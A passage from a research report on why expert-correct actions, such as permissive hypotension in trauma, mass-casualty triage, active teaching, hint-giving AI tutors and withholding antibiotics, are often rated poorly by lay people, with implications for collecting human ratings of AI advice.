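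| Full version of Morrison's trial, 2016 | Mean 50 against 65 | 65.5 against 69.1 |

The body resists low pressure by tightening its blood vessels, so many patients' blood pressure rose above the low target with little help. These trials compared two policies for giving fluid more than they compared two blood pressures, so a true benefit or harm of low pressure could have gone unnoticed.

The trials also differ on which patients benefit. Bickell's patients had penetrating wounds. In Schreiber's trial, 9% of patients with penetrating wounds died in both groups. Among those with blunt injuries, such as those from car crashes, 3% died with restricted fluids and 18% with standard care. Animal studies suggest the opposite. In one that Kudo and colleagues describe, pigs with blast injuries died more often when researchers held the systolic pressure at 80 than at 110. Kudo and colleagues suggest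 that low pressure may suit a single wound better than blunt injury, in which tissue with a poor blood supply may be damaged further.

The evidence is also limited by short transport times, which were about 12 minutes in Bickell's trial and averaged less than 15 in Schreiber's. LITFL's *Permissive hypotension* notes that patients in Darwin, Australia, take more than six hours on average to reach a trauma center. A blood pressure that the kidneys and gut can tolerate for half an hour may damage them over six hours.

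Recent publications have not settled these questions. *Is it time to reframe resuscitation in trauma?* (2025) calls the evidence less robust than that for other treatments and the usual cutoffs arbitrary. *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Hemorrhagic Shock*, a review from July 2026, still relies on Tran's meta-analysis. The European guideline grades its recommendation fairly strong (1B) but cautions that the trials were small and calls for larger ones. EMOttawa Blog rates the same evidence lower and prefers a target of 90, the top of the European range.

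There is therefore a fairly good case against giving a bleeding patient large volumes of salt solution, but only a weak one for any exact blood pressure target. A rater who objects to a target of 80 instead of 90 is not contradicting settled science.

### Why a head injury reverses the advice

An injured brain can swell or bleed inside a skull that cannot expand, which raises the pressure around it. Blood reaches the brain only to the extent that the pressure in the arteries exceeds the pressure in the skull. Doctors call the difference the cerebral perfusion pressure:

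cerebral perfusion pressure = mean arterial pressure − pressure inside the skull

Suppose the pressure inside a bleeding patient's skull has risen to 20 mmHg. A mean arterial pressure of 55 is within the European target for bleeding patients, but it leaves a pressure of only 35 (55 minus 20) to push blood through the brain. According to LITFL, brain injury guidelines recommend more than 60. To reach even 60, this patient needs a mean arterial pressure of 80, which is the European guideline's minimum for severe head injury.

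Low pressure can therefore starve brain tissue that survived the original injury. Taming the SRU's *Air Care Series* describes a 2017 study of 3,844 patients with moderate to severe brain injury, in which the risk of death rose steadily as systolic pressure before arrival fell, with no threshold below which the danger began. The study was observational, so part of the pattern may arise because the most severely injured patients also have the lowest pressures.

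Owattanapanich and colleagues did find lower mortality with restricted fluids even in a subgroup of patients with brain injuries. But two of the three studies they discuss kept the systolic pressure near 90 or the mean at 60 to 70, and none reported how well survivors could function. Owattanapanich and colleagues did not think this was enough evidence to recommend the practice for these patients.

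Spinal cord injuries also reverse the advice, because the cord needs a steady blood supply too. The hardest cases combine heavy bleeding with a head injury. For these, EMOttawa Blog advises replacing blood first, aiming for a systolic pressure of about 120, and then adding noradrenaline to bring the mean pressure to at least 80 or 85. The European guideline describes the best balance between fluids and such drugs as unclear, which makes stopping the bleeding even more urgent.

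### What a rater would need to know

Nobody appears to have studied what lay people think of permissive hypotension. None of the trials or reviews above covers the question, so it is only a plausible guess that lay raters would mark it down. The nearest thing to public consultation came with Morrison's trial, which enrolled patients without their individual consent because they were too badly hurt to give it. Washington University Emergency Medicine (2018) reports that the researchers announced the study on radio, on television and in newspapers, and handed out bracelets that people could wear to opt out. The announcements and bracelets did not measure what residents thought of the treatment.

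Even a rater who knows all of this research can misjudge a case if the description is too short. For example, a report might say only, "A man has a systolic pressure of 84 after an injury. The ambulance crew gives him no fluid and sets off for the hospital." One more fact can change whether the crew made the right decision.

| Fact missing from the report | How it changes the verdict |
|---|---|
| He has a stab wound in the abdomen, he is awake, and a surgeon is ready ten minutes away. | The crew is probably right. |
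| He also hit his head, and his pupils are unequal. | Leaving his pressure at 84 is dangerous. |
| The nearest surgeon is six hours away. | The trials offer little guidance. |
| He is elderly and has had high blood pressure for years. | The low target may be unsafe for him. |
| Air trapped in his chest is causing the low pressure. | The crew has missed the cause, and needs to release the air. |

A lay rater who believes that low blood pressure is always bad will wrongly fault the crew in the stabbing case and rightly fault it in the head injury case. If taught that "trauma teams leave blood pressure low", the same rater will get the stabbing case right and the head injury case wrong. A trauma surgeon who read only the two-sentence report could not grade it reliably either, but would know to ask about any head injury, the wound and the distance to the hospital.

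Here a rater may understand the medicine but lack a relevant fact about the patient, unlike in the OCD example, where a rater could see all six questions and still misunderstand them. If an AI model has read the patient's full record and the rater has seen only a summary, the rater may penalize the model for correctly using information the summary left out. More medical training for the rater would not fix this. Developers who collect ratings of emergency advice can reduce the problem by including the site of the bleeding, any sign of head or spinal injury and the time to surgery in every case description, and by letting raters answer that they cannot tell.

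## Why does triage pass over some of the worst injured, and does the public object?

After a bombing or a train crash, the right decision about one patient depends on that patient's condition, how many other people are hurt and how many surgeons are available. Triage means sorting patients into an order for treatment. In a mass-casualty incident, when more people are injured than the available staff can treat, responders may pass over somebody close to death to help somebody less badly hurt. An onlooker could take this for abandonment.

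On an ordinary day, emergency department staff see the sickest patient first. Bunnik (2023) points out in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* that this rule assumes the others can wait. A patient with a broken wrist loses little by waiting an hour. After a bombing, several people may be bleeding to death at once, and if staff spend an hour on one of them, two others can die. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, describes a change from the greatest good for each individual to the greatest good for the greatest number, which he says is foreign to the way doctors train.

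### How responders sort the injured

One widely taught system is SALT, which stands for sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment or transport. An American committee put it together from parts of older systems and published it in *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008). It works in four steps:

1. The responder calls on everyone who can walk to go to a particular spot, then asks the rest to wave.
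2. The responder goes first to people who lie still or are bleeding heavily, then to those who waved, and last to those who walked.
3. With each person, the responder gives any quick treatment that could save a life, such as stopping heavy bleeding, opening the airway or releasing air trapped in the chest.
4. The responder assigns the person to one of five categories, each with its own color of tag.

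The category depends on whether the person is breathing and on four further checks, which University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage Handout* sets out as a flow chart. The checks are whether the person obeys commands or moves purposefully, has a pulse in an arm or leg, is breathing without distress, and has any major bleeding under control.

| Category | What the responder finds |
|---|---|
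| Dead (black) | The person is not breathing, even with an open airway. |
| Minimal (green) | All four answers are yes, and the injuries are minor. |
| Delayed (yellow) | All four answers are yes, but the injuries are more serious. |
| Immediate (red) | At least one answer is no, and the person is likely to survive with the resources at hand. |
| Expectant (gray) | At least one answer is no, and the person is unlikely to survive with the resources at hand. |

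"Expectant" means responders expect the person to die. Frykberg's examples include severe head injuries, cardiac arrest, and deep burns over much of the body. The same injury can get a red tag after a two-car crash and a gray one after an earthquake, because responders have fewer resources for each patient after the earthquake. The committee wanted responders to recheck gray-tagged patients as help arrives, and then resuscitate them or make them comfortable. A responder who feels unable to judge a patient's chances can use a red tag until a more experienced colleague arrives.

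START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), an older American system, has no gray tag. In Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised*, a responder named Juntunen recalls meeting a patient who was expected to die and having to move on to another "for whom we had resources".

The evidence for any of these systems is thin. *Mass Casualty Triage* describes a 2002 train crash in which responders used START on 132 patients. Judged by the patients' outcomes, responders had tagged 48% correctly, 49% as too urgent and 2% as not urgent enough. The committee also noted that medicine had no agreed standard for judging whether a triage decision was correct. More recently, *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* still says it is difficult to tell which system is best.

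### One surgical team and four patients

In a hypothetical example, one surgical team can operate for three hours before more help arrives, and any patient still waiting then has only the lower chance of survival.

| Patient | Chance with prompt surgery | Chance without it | Operating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: severe head and chest injuries | 20% | 0% | 3 hours |
| B: ruptured spleen | 90% | 20% | 2 hours |
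| C: shrapnel wound in the abdomen | 85% | 35% | 1 hour |
| D: open leg fracture | 98% | 95% | 1 hour |

Adding up the four patients' chances gives the expected number of survivors, which is the average over many incidents like this one.

| Rule | Operate on | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | A | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.95 = 1.70 |
| Best chance of survival first | D, then B | 0 + 0.90 + 0.35 + 0.98 = 2.23 |
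| Most lives saved | B and C | 0 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.95 = 2.70 |

Treating the sickest patient first leads to one more death on average. Choosing the patients with the best chances also falls short, because D would almost certainly survive anyway. To save the most lives, the team has to compare how much an hour of surgery raises each patient's chance of survival. It adds 50 percentage points for C, 35 for B, less than 7 for A, and 3 for D.

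The team should pass over A even if surgery were certain to save A, because the "sickest first" total would then rise only to 2.50, still below 2.70. Frykberg accepts this, writing that some survivors should go untreated even though doctors could possibly have saved them. But if a second team arrived in time, it should operate on A at once, which would bring the total to 2.90.

Responders at a real scene have no such table. A START check takes about 30 seconds, and a SALT responder answers the survival question with a yes or a no. The example shows why the rule makes sense, but a responder can follow it and still misjudge a patient.

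### When caution costs lives

Besides passing over the dying, responders hold back people with lesser injuries, which can also look callous because sending them all to the hospital urgently would seem safer. According to Frykberg, trauma centers normally accept an over-triage rate of about 50%, meaning that about half the patients sent for urgent care turn out not to be critically injured, so as not to miss anyone who is. But after a bombing, the extra patients can take up beds and staff that the critically injured need.

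The first evidence that this kills people came from *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988), which gathered published reports on 220 bombings with 3,357 casualties. On average, 59% of the people whom responders hospitalized or evacuated were not critically injured. Among the initial survivors whose injuries the reports described well enough to grade, 251 were critically injured, and 31 of them later died. In the major bombings, deaths among the critically injured rose with over-triage, which accounted for about 85% of the variation between incidents (r² = 0.845).

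Frykberg's 2002 review showed the same pattern in ten bombings or groups of bombings. The cases ranged from Guildford, England, in 1974, with 8% over-triage and no deaths among 22 critically injured survivors, to the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, with 80% over-triage and seven deaths among 19. *Mass Casualty Triage* cited this pattern as a reason to choose a triage system carefully.

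The figures do not show that over-triage caused the deaths. Some of the death rates are based on very few people. At the Old Bailey in London, one of four critically injured survivors died, and in Cu Chi, Vietnam, one of three. Distance may also have raised both over-triage and mortality. Beirut and Cu Chi were far from major hospitals, so nearly everyone had to be evacuated, and treatment came late. Six of the seven Beirut deaths were among people rescuers reached and treated more than six hours after the blast.

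*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) later found a less simple relationship, using a computer model of casualties passing through emergency bays and operating rooms. As over-triage increased, deaths could rise, fall or do some of each, depending on the reason for the increase. If responders became more careful not to miss critical injuries, for example, over-triage would rise, but more of the critically injured would reach a surgeon. In every scenario, the number of critical patients per staffed treatment unit affected deaths more than over-triage did. The model rests on assumed treatment times and death rates, but it fits the surgical example above, in which an unnecessary operation does harm only if somebody else needs the team.

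A rater who judges triage decisions one patient at a time will probably approve of sending a frightened person with a leg wound straight to the hospital. The case description does not mention the other patient who is worse off as a result.

### What the surveys found

Several surveys asked people about ventilators, hospital beds and donor organs, and some found broad public support for saving the most lives. No survey described here showed people a responder putting a gray tag on somebody.

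In 2020, the University of California wrote a policy for allocating life support if COVID-19 overwhelmed its hospitals. *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation* (Buhr, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reports how 1,067 lay people and 478 health professionals responded to the policy's principles. Lay people rated the aim of saving the most lives 9.04 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly higher than the professionals' 8.76. Lay people's views also matched the policy as a whole slightly better, at 76.8% compared with 74.2% for professionals.

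Professionals and lay people differed more on whether to pursue this aim by taking life support from a patient who was less likely to survive and giving it to one who was more likely to. Professionals rated this 6.41, while lay people rated it 5.40, close to the middle of the scale. The survey recruited respondents through social media and partner organizations, and 83% of the lay people had a university degree, so the lay sample does not represent the general public.

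In *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020), Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues surveyed 763 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Respondents imagined being a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, and could choose a patient or toss a coin. When one patient clearly had the better chance of survival, such as 80% against 10%, between 72% and 93% chose that patient. When the chances were 51% and 49%, about half chose to toss a coin. When asked to choose a policy without knowing which patient would be their relative, 90% favored giving the ventilator to the patient with the better chance.

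Between 58% and 86% of the UK respondents would even take a ventilator away from a patient already using it when the newcomer's chance was clearly better, although support was always somewhat lower than for withholding one. Wilkinson and colleagues did not survey professionals, so their results can't be used to compare the public's views with those of professionals.

Two other studies found that the public gives more weight to need. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) asked 1,267 people in Switzerland to judge the fairness of different allocation rules. For donor organs, 83.8% of lay people called "sickest first" fair, compared with 74.5% of general practitioners. Lay people also chose "sickest first" as the fairest rule for organs, for hospital beds in a flu epidemic and for joint replacements.

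The doctors differed more sharply from lay people over prognosis, meaning priority for those most likely to survive. For the hospital beds, their odds of calling this rule fair were 4.68 times those of lay people, after adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics. If half of a lay group called the rule fair, about 82% of comparable doctors would. Medical students mostly answered like the doctors, but other health professionals answered more like the public, so people who work in health care don't all share the view that triage officers act on.

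In *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation*, Sypek, Howell and colleagues (2021) had 1,082 members of the Australian public and 206 transplant professionals compare 29 principles. They converted each group's preferences to scores from 0 to 100. The public ranked priority for patients who had waited longest highest, at 100, and gave priority for the sickest about 94. The professionals ranked matching the kidneys likely to last longest with the patients likely to live longest highest. Yet the public also gave maximizing survival 89.3, slightly below the professionals' 93.0.

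The table lists the gaps for which figures are available for both groups. The kidney gap is only approximate because the scores were scaled separately for each group.

| Statement or rule | Lay people | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives (Buhr and colleagues, 1 to 10) | 9.04 | 8.76 | Lay people 0.3 higher |
| Move life support to a likelier survivor (Buhr and colleagues, 1 to 10) | 5.40 | 6.41 | Professionals 1.0 higher |
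| "Sickest first" is fair for organs (Krütli and colleagues) | 83.8% | 74.5% | Lay people 9.3 points higher |
| Maximize survival from kidneys (Sypek and colleagues, 0 to 100) | 89.3 | 93.0 | Professionals 3.7 higher |

Bunnik reviewed the research on organ allocation and found no single public preference and little evidence that the public and professionals weigh need and benefit differently. That may understate the differences in the Swiss and Australian results, but the gaps above are modest, and the Californian gap on the aim of saving lives is in the opposite direction.

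The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. In *Public Attitudes Toward Priority Setting Principles in Health Care During COVID-19*, Tinghög and Strand (2022) asked 1,553 Swedes to rate principles from 1 to 7. Priority for patients whose treatment was "cost-effective" scored 3.64, while priority for patients in whom a limited effort would have a large effect, nearly the same idea, scored 4.89. Priority for patients in worse health scored 5.07, so respondents endorsed need and benefit almost equally.

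People may also accept a rule but dislike seeing someone apply it. Tinghög and Strand cite research in which people with and without clinical experience supported rationing more readily as a general policy than at a patient's bedside. Similarly, the Californian respondents endorsed saving the most lives but were lukewarm about moving life support. Raters of an AI model's advice usually judge a particular action, so surveys about principles may overstate how highly they would rate it.

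### Disagreement over facts and over values

A lay rater may mark down the team that passed over patient A because the rater thinks that A would probably have survived surgery, or that B and C could safely have waited. Both are beliefs about facts. If B and C each had an 80% chance of survival without prompt surgery, operating on A would give 2.75 expected survivors, compared with 2.70 for operating on B and C. A rater who believed this would share the team's aim and be wrong only about the medicine, which a surgeon is better placed to judge.

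Another rater might accept every number in the table and still think the person in greatest danger should be helped first. Prioritarianism is the philosophical view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Its critics reply that treating the sickest first can use up resources on people who gain almost nothing from them. Its defenders think it is unfair to abandon the people in the worst state, and a surgeon's training doesn't settle which side is right.

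Surveys often mix the two kinds of disagreement. Buckwalter and Peterson (2020), in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that Americans agreed both with saving the most lives and with putting the worst-off first. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that some of those respondents may have assumed the sickest patients would benefit most from treatment, when they may be less likely to survive. Respondents to the UK survey could not make that mistake because they were told each patient's chances, and most chose the patient more likely to survive. The Australian survey did not explain what each principle would lead to. Factual misunderstanding may therefore explain part of the public's preference for putting the worst-off first, although the surveys also differed in country, year and the resource being allocated.

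Many lay people would rather leave the decision to doctors. The Swedish respondents rated physicians and other medical professionals 5.95 out of 7 as the main decision-makers, compared with 3.41 for ethicists and less than 3 for politicians. Many Australians wrote that they felt poorly equipped to choose and that expert doctors should do it. Tinghög and Strand suspect that people think priority setting depends only on medical facts, not values. If so, some of this deference rests on a misunderstanding, because doctors would also be making value judgments.

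Majority public opinion does not settle the question of values either. Bunnik notes that lay people consistently want to give lower priority to patients who damaged their own health, for instance by drinking. She argues that this is unjustified, partly because addiction is largely beyond a patient's control.

A developer who collects ratings of triage advice can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking raters two questions. The first is who would survive under each choice, and an expert can correct their answers. The second, asked after raters see the best available estimates, is who should go first. A rater who still chooses patient A has expressed a moral view, and the developer should not record it as an error.

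## Which other correct actions are rated badly, and what do the cases share?

Outside medicine, teaching is the best-measured case. A good teacher often holds back a solution so that students try the problem themselves, which can seem unhelpful to a student who is stuck. Researchers can quickly check students' ratings by asking how much they learned from the class and then testing them.

### Learning more but feeling it less

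Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared two ways of teaching introductory physics to 149 Harvard students. In the active classes, students worked on problems in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping. The instructor explained the solution only afterwards. In the lectures, the instructor explained the same solution straight away and students copied it onto the same handout.

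Students were randomly split into two groups. One had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids, while the other had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The instructors had not seen the tests, and the person who wrote them had not seen the course materials.

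Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow bell curves, the average student in an active class outscored about 68% of the lecture group but had a weaker feeling of learning than about 71% of that group. Students also rated the lectures higher for quality and were more likely to want all their physics courses taught that way, so a university that chose between the two methods by student ratings would have picked the one that produced lower test scores.

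Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook a smooth explanation for learning and wrongly took their own struggle as a sign that they weren't learning. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 called the active classes disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. In both kinds of class, students who rated the instructor as effective also felt that they had learned more. This last finding is weak support, because a student who enjoyed a class may give high marks on every question.

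The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they're learning less!* (2023), finds the result believable but doubts this explanation. He thinks it more plausible that struggling with problems shows students how much they don't know. In that case, their lower ratings would be partly accurate about how much they still had to learn. Readers of his post added that the gain was about one more correct answer out of 12, and that few real courses consist only of lectures.

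A later trial limits the claim further. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same design with 146 second-year medical students at Baylor College of Medicine, teaching high blood pressure and how to read electrocardiograms. Students again scored higher after the active session, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was among those who had earned lower grades the year before. But they also felt that they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations, whereas the Harvard students had felt that they learned less by the same amount.

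The trials differ in several ways that might explain this. The Baylor students had already taken team-based classes in their first year. They also discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, so they had less time to get frustrated. Neither trial tested these explanations.

In two other randomized trials, ratings did not match results, but there was no clear difference in learning. One compared lectures with a flipped class, in which students study the material beforehand and do exercises in class. The other tested the jigsaw method, in which each student learns one part of a topic and teaches it to the rest of the group.

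| Trial | Test results, compared with ordinary teaching | Students' opinion, compared with ordinary teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Deslauriers and colleagues, physics | 0.46 standard deviations higher | 0.56 standard deviations lower |
| Boedeker and colleagues, medicine | 0.27 standard deviations higher | 0.56 standard deviations higher |
| Flipped class | Equal | Higher |
| Jigsaw method, anatomy and physiology | No significant difference | 42% expected better grades, against 87% |

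In the flipped-class trial, *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions*, students could look up everyone's anonymized grades during the semester, and the grades were nearly identical in the two groups. The lecture students still believed they were getting an inferior education and lower scores. In *The Jigsaw teaching method compared to traditional teaching*, the two groups differed in the grades they expected but not in how well they thought they understood the material, so the ratings also depended on the wording of the question.

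Larger surveys are no more consistent. Park, Harlow and colleagues (2021) surveyed 4,257 students in 25 large science and engineering classes for *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*. They adjusted for differences between students, instructors and classes, and found that 67.5% of students in active classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lectures. Students also thought that instructors in active classes ran group work better, which narrowed the gap. By contrast, the review *Active learning in undergraduate classroom dental education* found that active learning appeared to improve satisfaction in 66 of 76 evaluations.

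Learners therefore don't always mark down good teaching, but their ratings are a poor guide to how much they have learned. Preparing students may help. At the start of another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why active learning can feel worse than it is, and 75% of students later said the talk had improved their view of it. But Deslauriers and colleagues had no comparison group, and students may come to like active classes over a semester anyway.

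### What students want from an AI tutor

Suppose a student stuck on 3x + 5 = 20 asks a chatbot for x. The chatbot can reply that x is 5 or ask what the student could subtract from both sides. The second reply probably teaches more, even though it doesn't answer the student's question.

In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 50 educators and 90 students which kind of help an AI programming assistant should give. Most educators (62%) favored indirect help such as hints, while most students (68%) favored direct answers.

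Students and educators agreed more than you would expect from these figures. Both rated asking the AI to write the code as the least valuable kind of request for learning. Both also preferred that the instructor set the maximum amount of help and the student choose within that limit. Many students may therefore know that a direct answer teaches them little, but want one because they are stuck or have a deadline. Also, 60% of the educators had taught for three years or less, so not all of them were seasoned experts.

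Experiments give the educators some support. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI. All later took an exam without help.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam score, compared with no AI |
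|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The ordinary chatbot would have looked like a success to anyone who judged it by the practice session. Bastani and colleagues found that even the students who had used it did not think they had learned less. But students who used the hint-giving version did not score higher on the exam than students without AI, so the trial shows that hints avoided a harm, not that they taught more than ordinary practice.

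Other experiments partly support this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading but made them less persistent and less successful once they had to work alone. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a study session scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test than students without it, and were still ahead a week later. They did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so they failed to notice a benefit rather than a harm.

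*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools. Pupils tutored by LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching, did at least as well as those tutored by humans on every learning outcome measured. A human tutor checked each of the model's messages before the pupil saw it, and approved more than 76% with little or no change.

*Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) explains why Google had not yet used human preferences to train an earlier AI tutor. Raters usually compare two single replies, but the value of a hint depends on what the student does next. Several different replies may be equally good, which makes raters less consistent. It is also unclear whether developers should ask learners, educators or both what good teaching is, and how to combine the answers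 if the two groups disagree.

The survey of programmers shows how much that last choice matters. Most students would vote for a tutor that gives answers, while most educators would vote for one that does not. Mixing the two groups would not settle the question, because the result would depend on how many of each the developer hired. Jurenka and colleagues add that developers usually train models to be as helpful as possible in a single reply, so the models tend to give answers away even without further training on students' votes.

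Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* that Google's LearnLM team has since used RLHF to teach its model to guide students. Neagu and colleagues also studied 9,490 tutoring chats and found that real students often ignore hints and steer the chatbot toward what they want. In one chat, the chatbot kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

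Neagu and colleagues don't think skipping hints always harms students. A student who has already solved the equation and only wants to check the result gains nothing from being asked what to subtract. A hint is the expert-correct reply only when the student is trying to learn the method.

### Satisfied patients and healthy patients

Medicine has a larger version of the teaching problem, because many hospitals and clinics use patients' ratings to judge care. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analyzed survey data from 51,946 American adults. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and were more likely to be admitted to a hospital. They were also 26% more likely to die during the follow-up period, after adjustment for health and other characteristics.

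The study cannot show that doctors please patients with treatments that harm them. Very ill people may get more of their doctors' time and be grateful for it, and no survey captures every difference in health. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalyzed data from the same survey. They found the link between satisfaction and death only for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, the opposite of what one would expect if bad care were the cause. More than half of patients also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year.

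However, Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* and found that better patient experience generally went together with safer and more effective care. The problem is therefore limited to particular decisions that patients dislike, and high overall satisfaction is not a reliable sign of bad medicine.

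Refusing to prescribe antibiotics for a cold is one such decision. Antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause most colds, but they can have side effects and they encourage resistant bacteria. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction in Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) examined 8,437 online consultations. Patients gave the doctor five stars out of five in 90.9% of consultations that ended with an antibiotic, 86.0% of those that ended with another drug, and 72.5% of those that ended with no prescription.

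Some of these patients may have needed an antibiotic, and the researchers did not assign the prescriptions at random. Still, patients prescribed another drug gave higher ratings than those prescribed nothing, and this difference was nearly three quarters as large as the one for antibiotics. Many patients may have cared less about getting an antibiotic than about the doctor doing something.

*The Relationship Between Perceived Parental Expectations and Pediatrician Antimicrobial Prescribing Behavior* (Mangione-Smith, McGlynn and colleagues, 1999) found that parents who did not get an antibiotic they had expected were no less satisfied. Parents were less satisfied when the doctor did not communicate with them as they had hoped. Yet for illnesses the doctors thought were viral, they prescribed antibiotics 62% of the time when they believed the parent wanted them, and 7% of the time when they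 did not believe this. The doctors were responding to a bad rating they expected, but the parents might not have given one.

### Four features that make a good action look bad

The cases so far come from very different fields, but four features recur. The action's downsides may appear before its benefits. The rater may be unable to see a fact that determines whether the action is correct. The action may harm one person to help several others. The expert may hold back where people expect action.

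| Expert-correct action | Cost now, benefit later | Deciding fact out of view | Harm to one, benefit to many | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure therapy for OCD | Distress in the session, fewer symptoms afterwards | Reassurance strengthens the doubt | No | The therapist does not comfort the patient |
| Permissive hypotension | Low pressure now, better odds of survival | Higher pressure can dislodge a clot | No | The team gives little or no fluid |
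| Passing over a dying patient in triage | None for the patient passed over | Who else is waiting, and their chances | Yes | The team does not operate |
| Active teaching | Confusion in class, a better test score | What students can do on their own | No | The instructor delays the solution |
| An AI tutor that gives hints | Slower progress now, no loss on the exam | Whether the student wants to learn or only to check | No | The tutor does not give the answer |
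| No antibiotic for a virus | Disappointment now, no side effects | The illness is viral | Partly, through less resistance | The doctor does not prescribe |

Triage is the only one of these cases in which the person who bears the burden gets nothing in return. The patient with the untreated cold, the student and the person with OCD would all have reason to approve if they knew the outcome. In triage, the relatives of a patient who died without surgery could still object even if they knew all the facts.

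Every row involves holding back, partly because of how these cases were chosen. Correct actions can also look bad because they seem too forceful, such as a painful operation. The table shows what to look for in a new case, but it cannot show how common each feature is among all the actions that raters misjudge.

### Why holding back looks wrong

Psychologists call the tendency to prefer action even when doing nothing would work better action bias. The best-known example comes from soccer. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) studied 286 penalty kicks. Goalkeepers stayed in the center for only 6.3% of them, although they stopped a third of the kicks when they stayed and about one in seven when they jumped.

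The figure for staying comes from only about 18 kicks. It also may not last, since kickers would stop aiming at the center if goalkeepers stayed there more often.

In *Cure Me Even If It Kills Me*, Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) asked people to imagine that they had a cancer that doctors could either watch or remove. About two thirds chose surgery even when they were told that it lowered their chance of survival. These choices were imaginary, but they fit the higher ratings of doctors who prescribe something.

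Other experiments found the opposite, omission bias, which is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal or greater harm from a failure to act. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) found that many people would refuse to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could cause death, even when the disease was much more likely to kill.

Attempts to replicate this result have had mixed success. Connolly and Reb (2003) blamed how the original questions were asked, and found no general reluctance to vaccinate in their own versions. Baron and Ritov (2004) found omission bias again with revised methods, but some of their participants favored action instead. Support for a related effect is firmer. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) replicated an older experiment in which people judged someone who caused harm by acting as less moral than someone who let the same harm happen.

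Omission bias should make onlookers more forgiving of a trauma team that gives no fluid, while action bias should make them less forgiving. Choosing whichever bias fits after seeing a bad rating therefore does very little to explain it.

Which of them applies may depend on what people expect in the situation. In *The inaction effect in the psychology of regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) described two soccer coaches whose teams lost, one who had changed the lineup and one who had not. When people knew nothing about earlier matches, they thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When both teams had also lost their previous match, people thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret. A patient with low blood pressure or a student who is stuck is in a similar position to the losing team, because something is already wrong and it is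 somebody's job to fix it.

Raters may also give too much weight to how an experience feels, especially at the end. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 people complete two trials. In one, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. By the same logic, a class that ends in confusion or a consultation that ends without a prescription may get a worse rating than it deserves.

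Fluent delivery can mislead in the same way. Deslauriers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Those who watched the fluent lecturer expected to remember more but remembered the same amount as the others.

Deslauriers and colleagues also cite evidence that difficulty makes people think harder, including a study in which students learned more from text in hard-to-read fonts. But Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) pooled such experiments in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes in a Text-Based Educational Context* and found that hard-to-read text did not improve learning, although it made readers think they had learned less. A lesson that feels worse sometimes has no hidden benefit, so rewarding an AI tutor just for making students struggle would also be a mistake.

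## How often do lay raters and experts disagree about AI answers?

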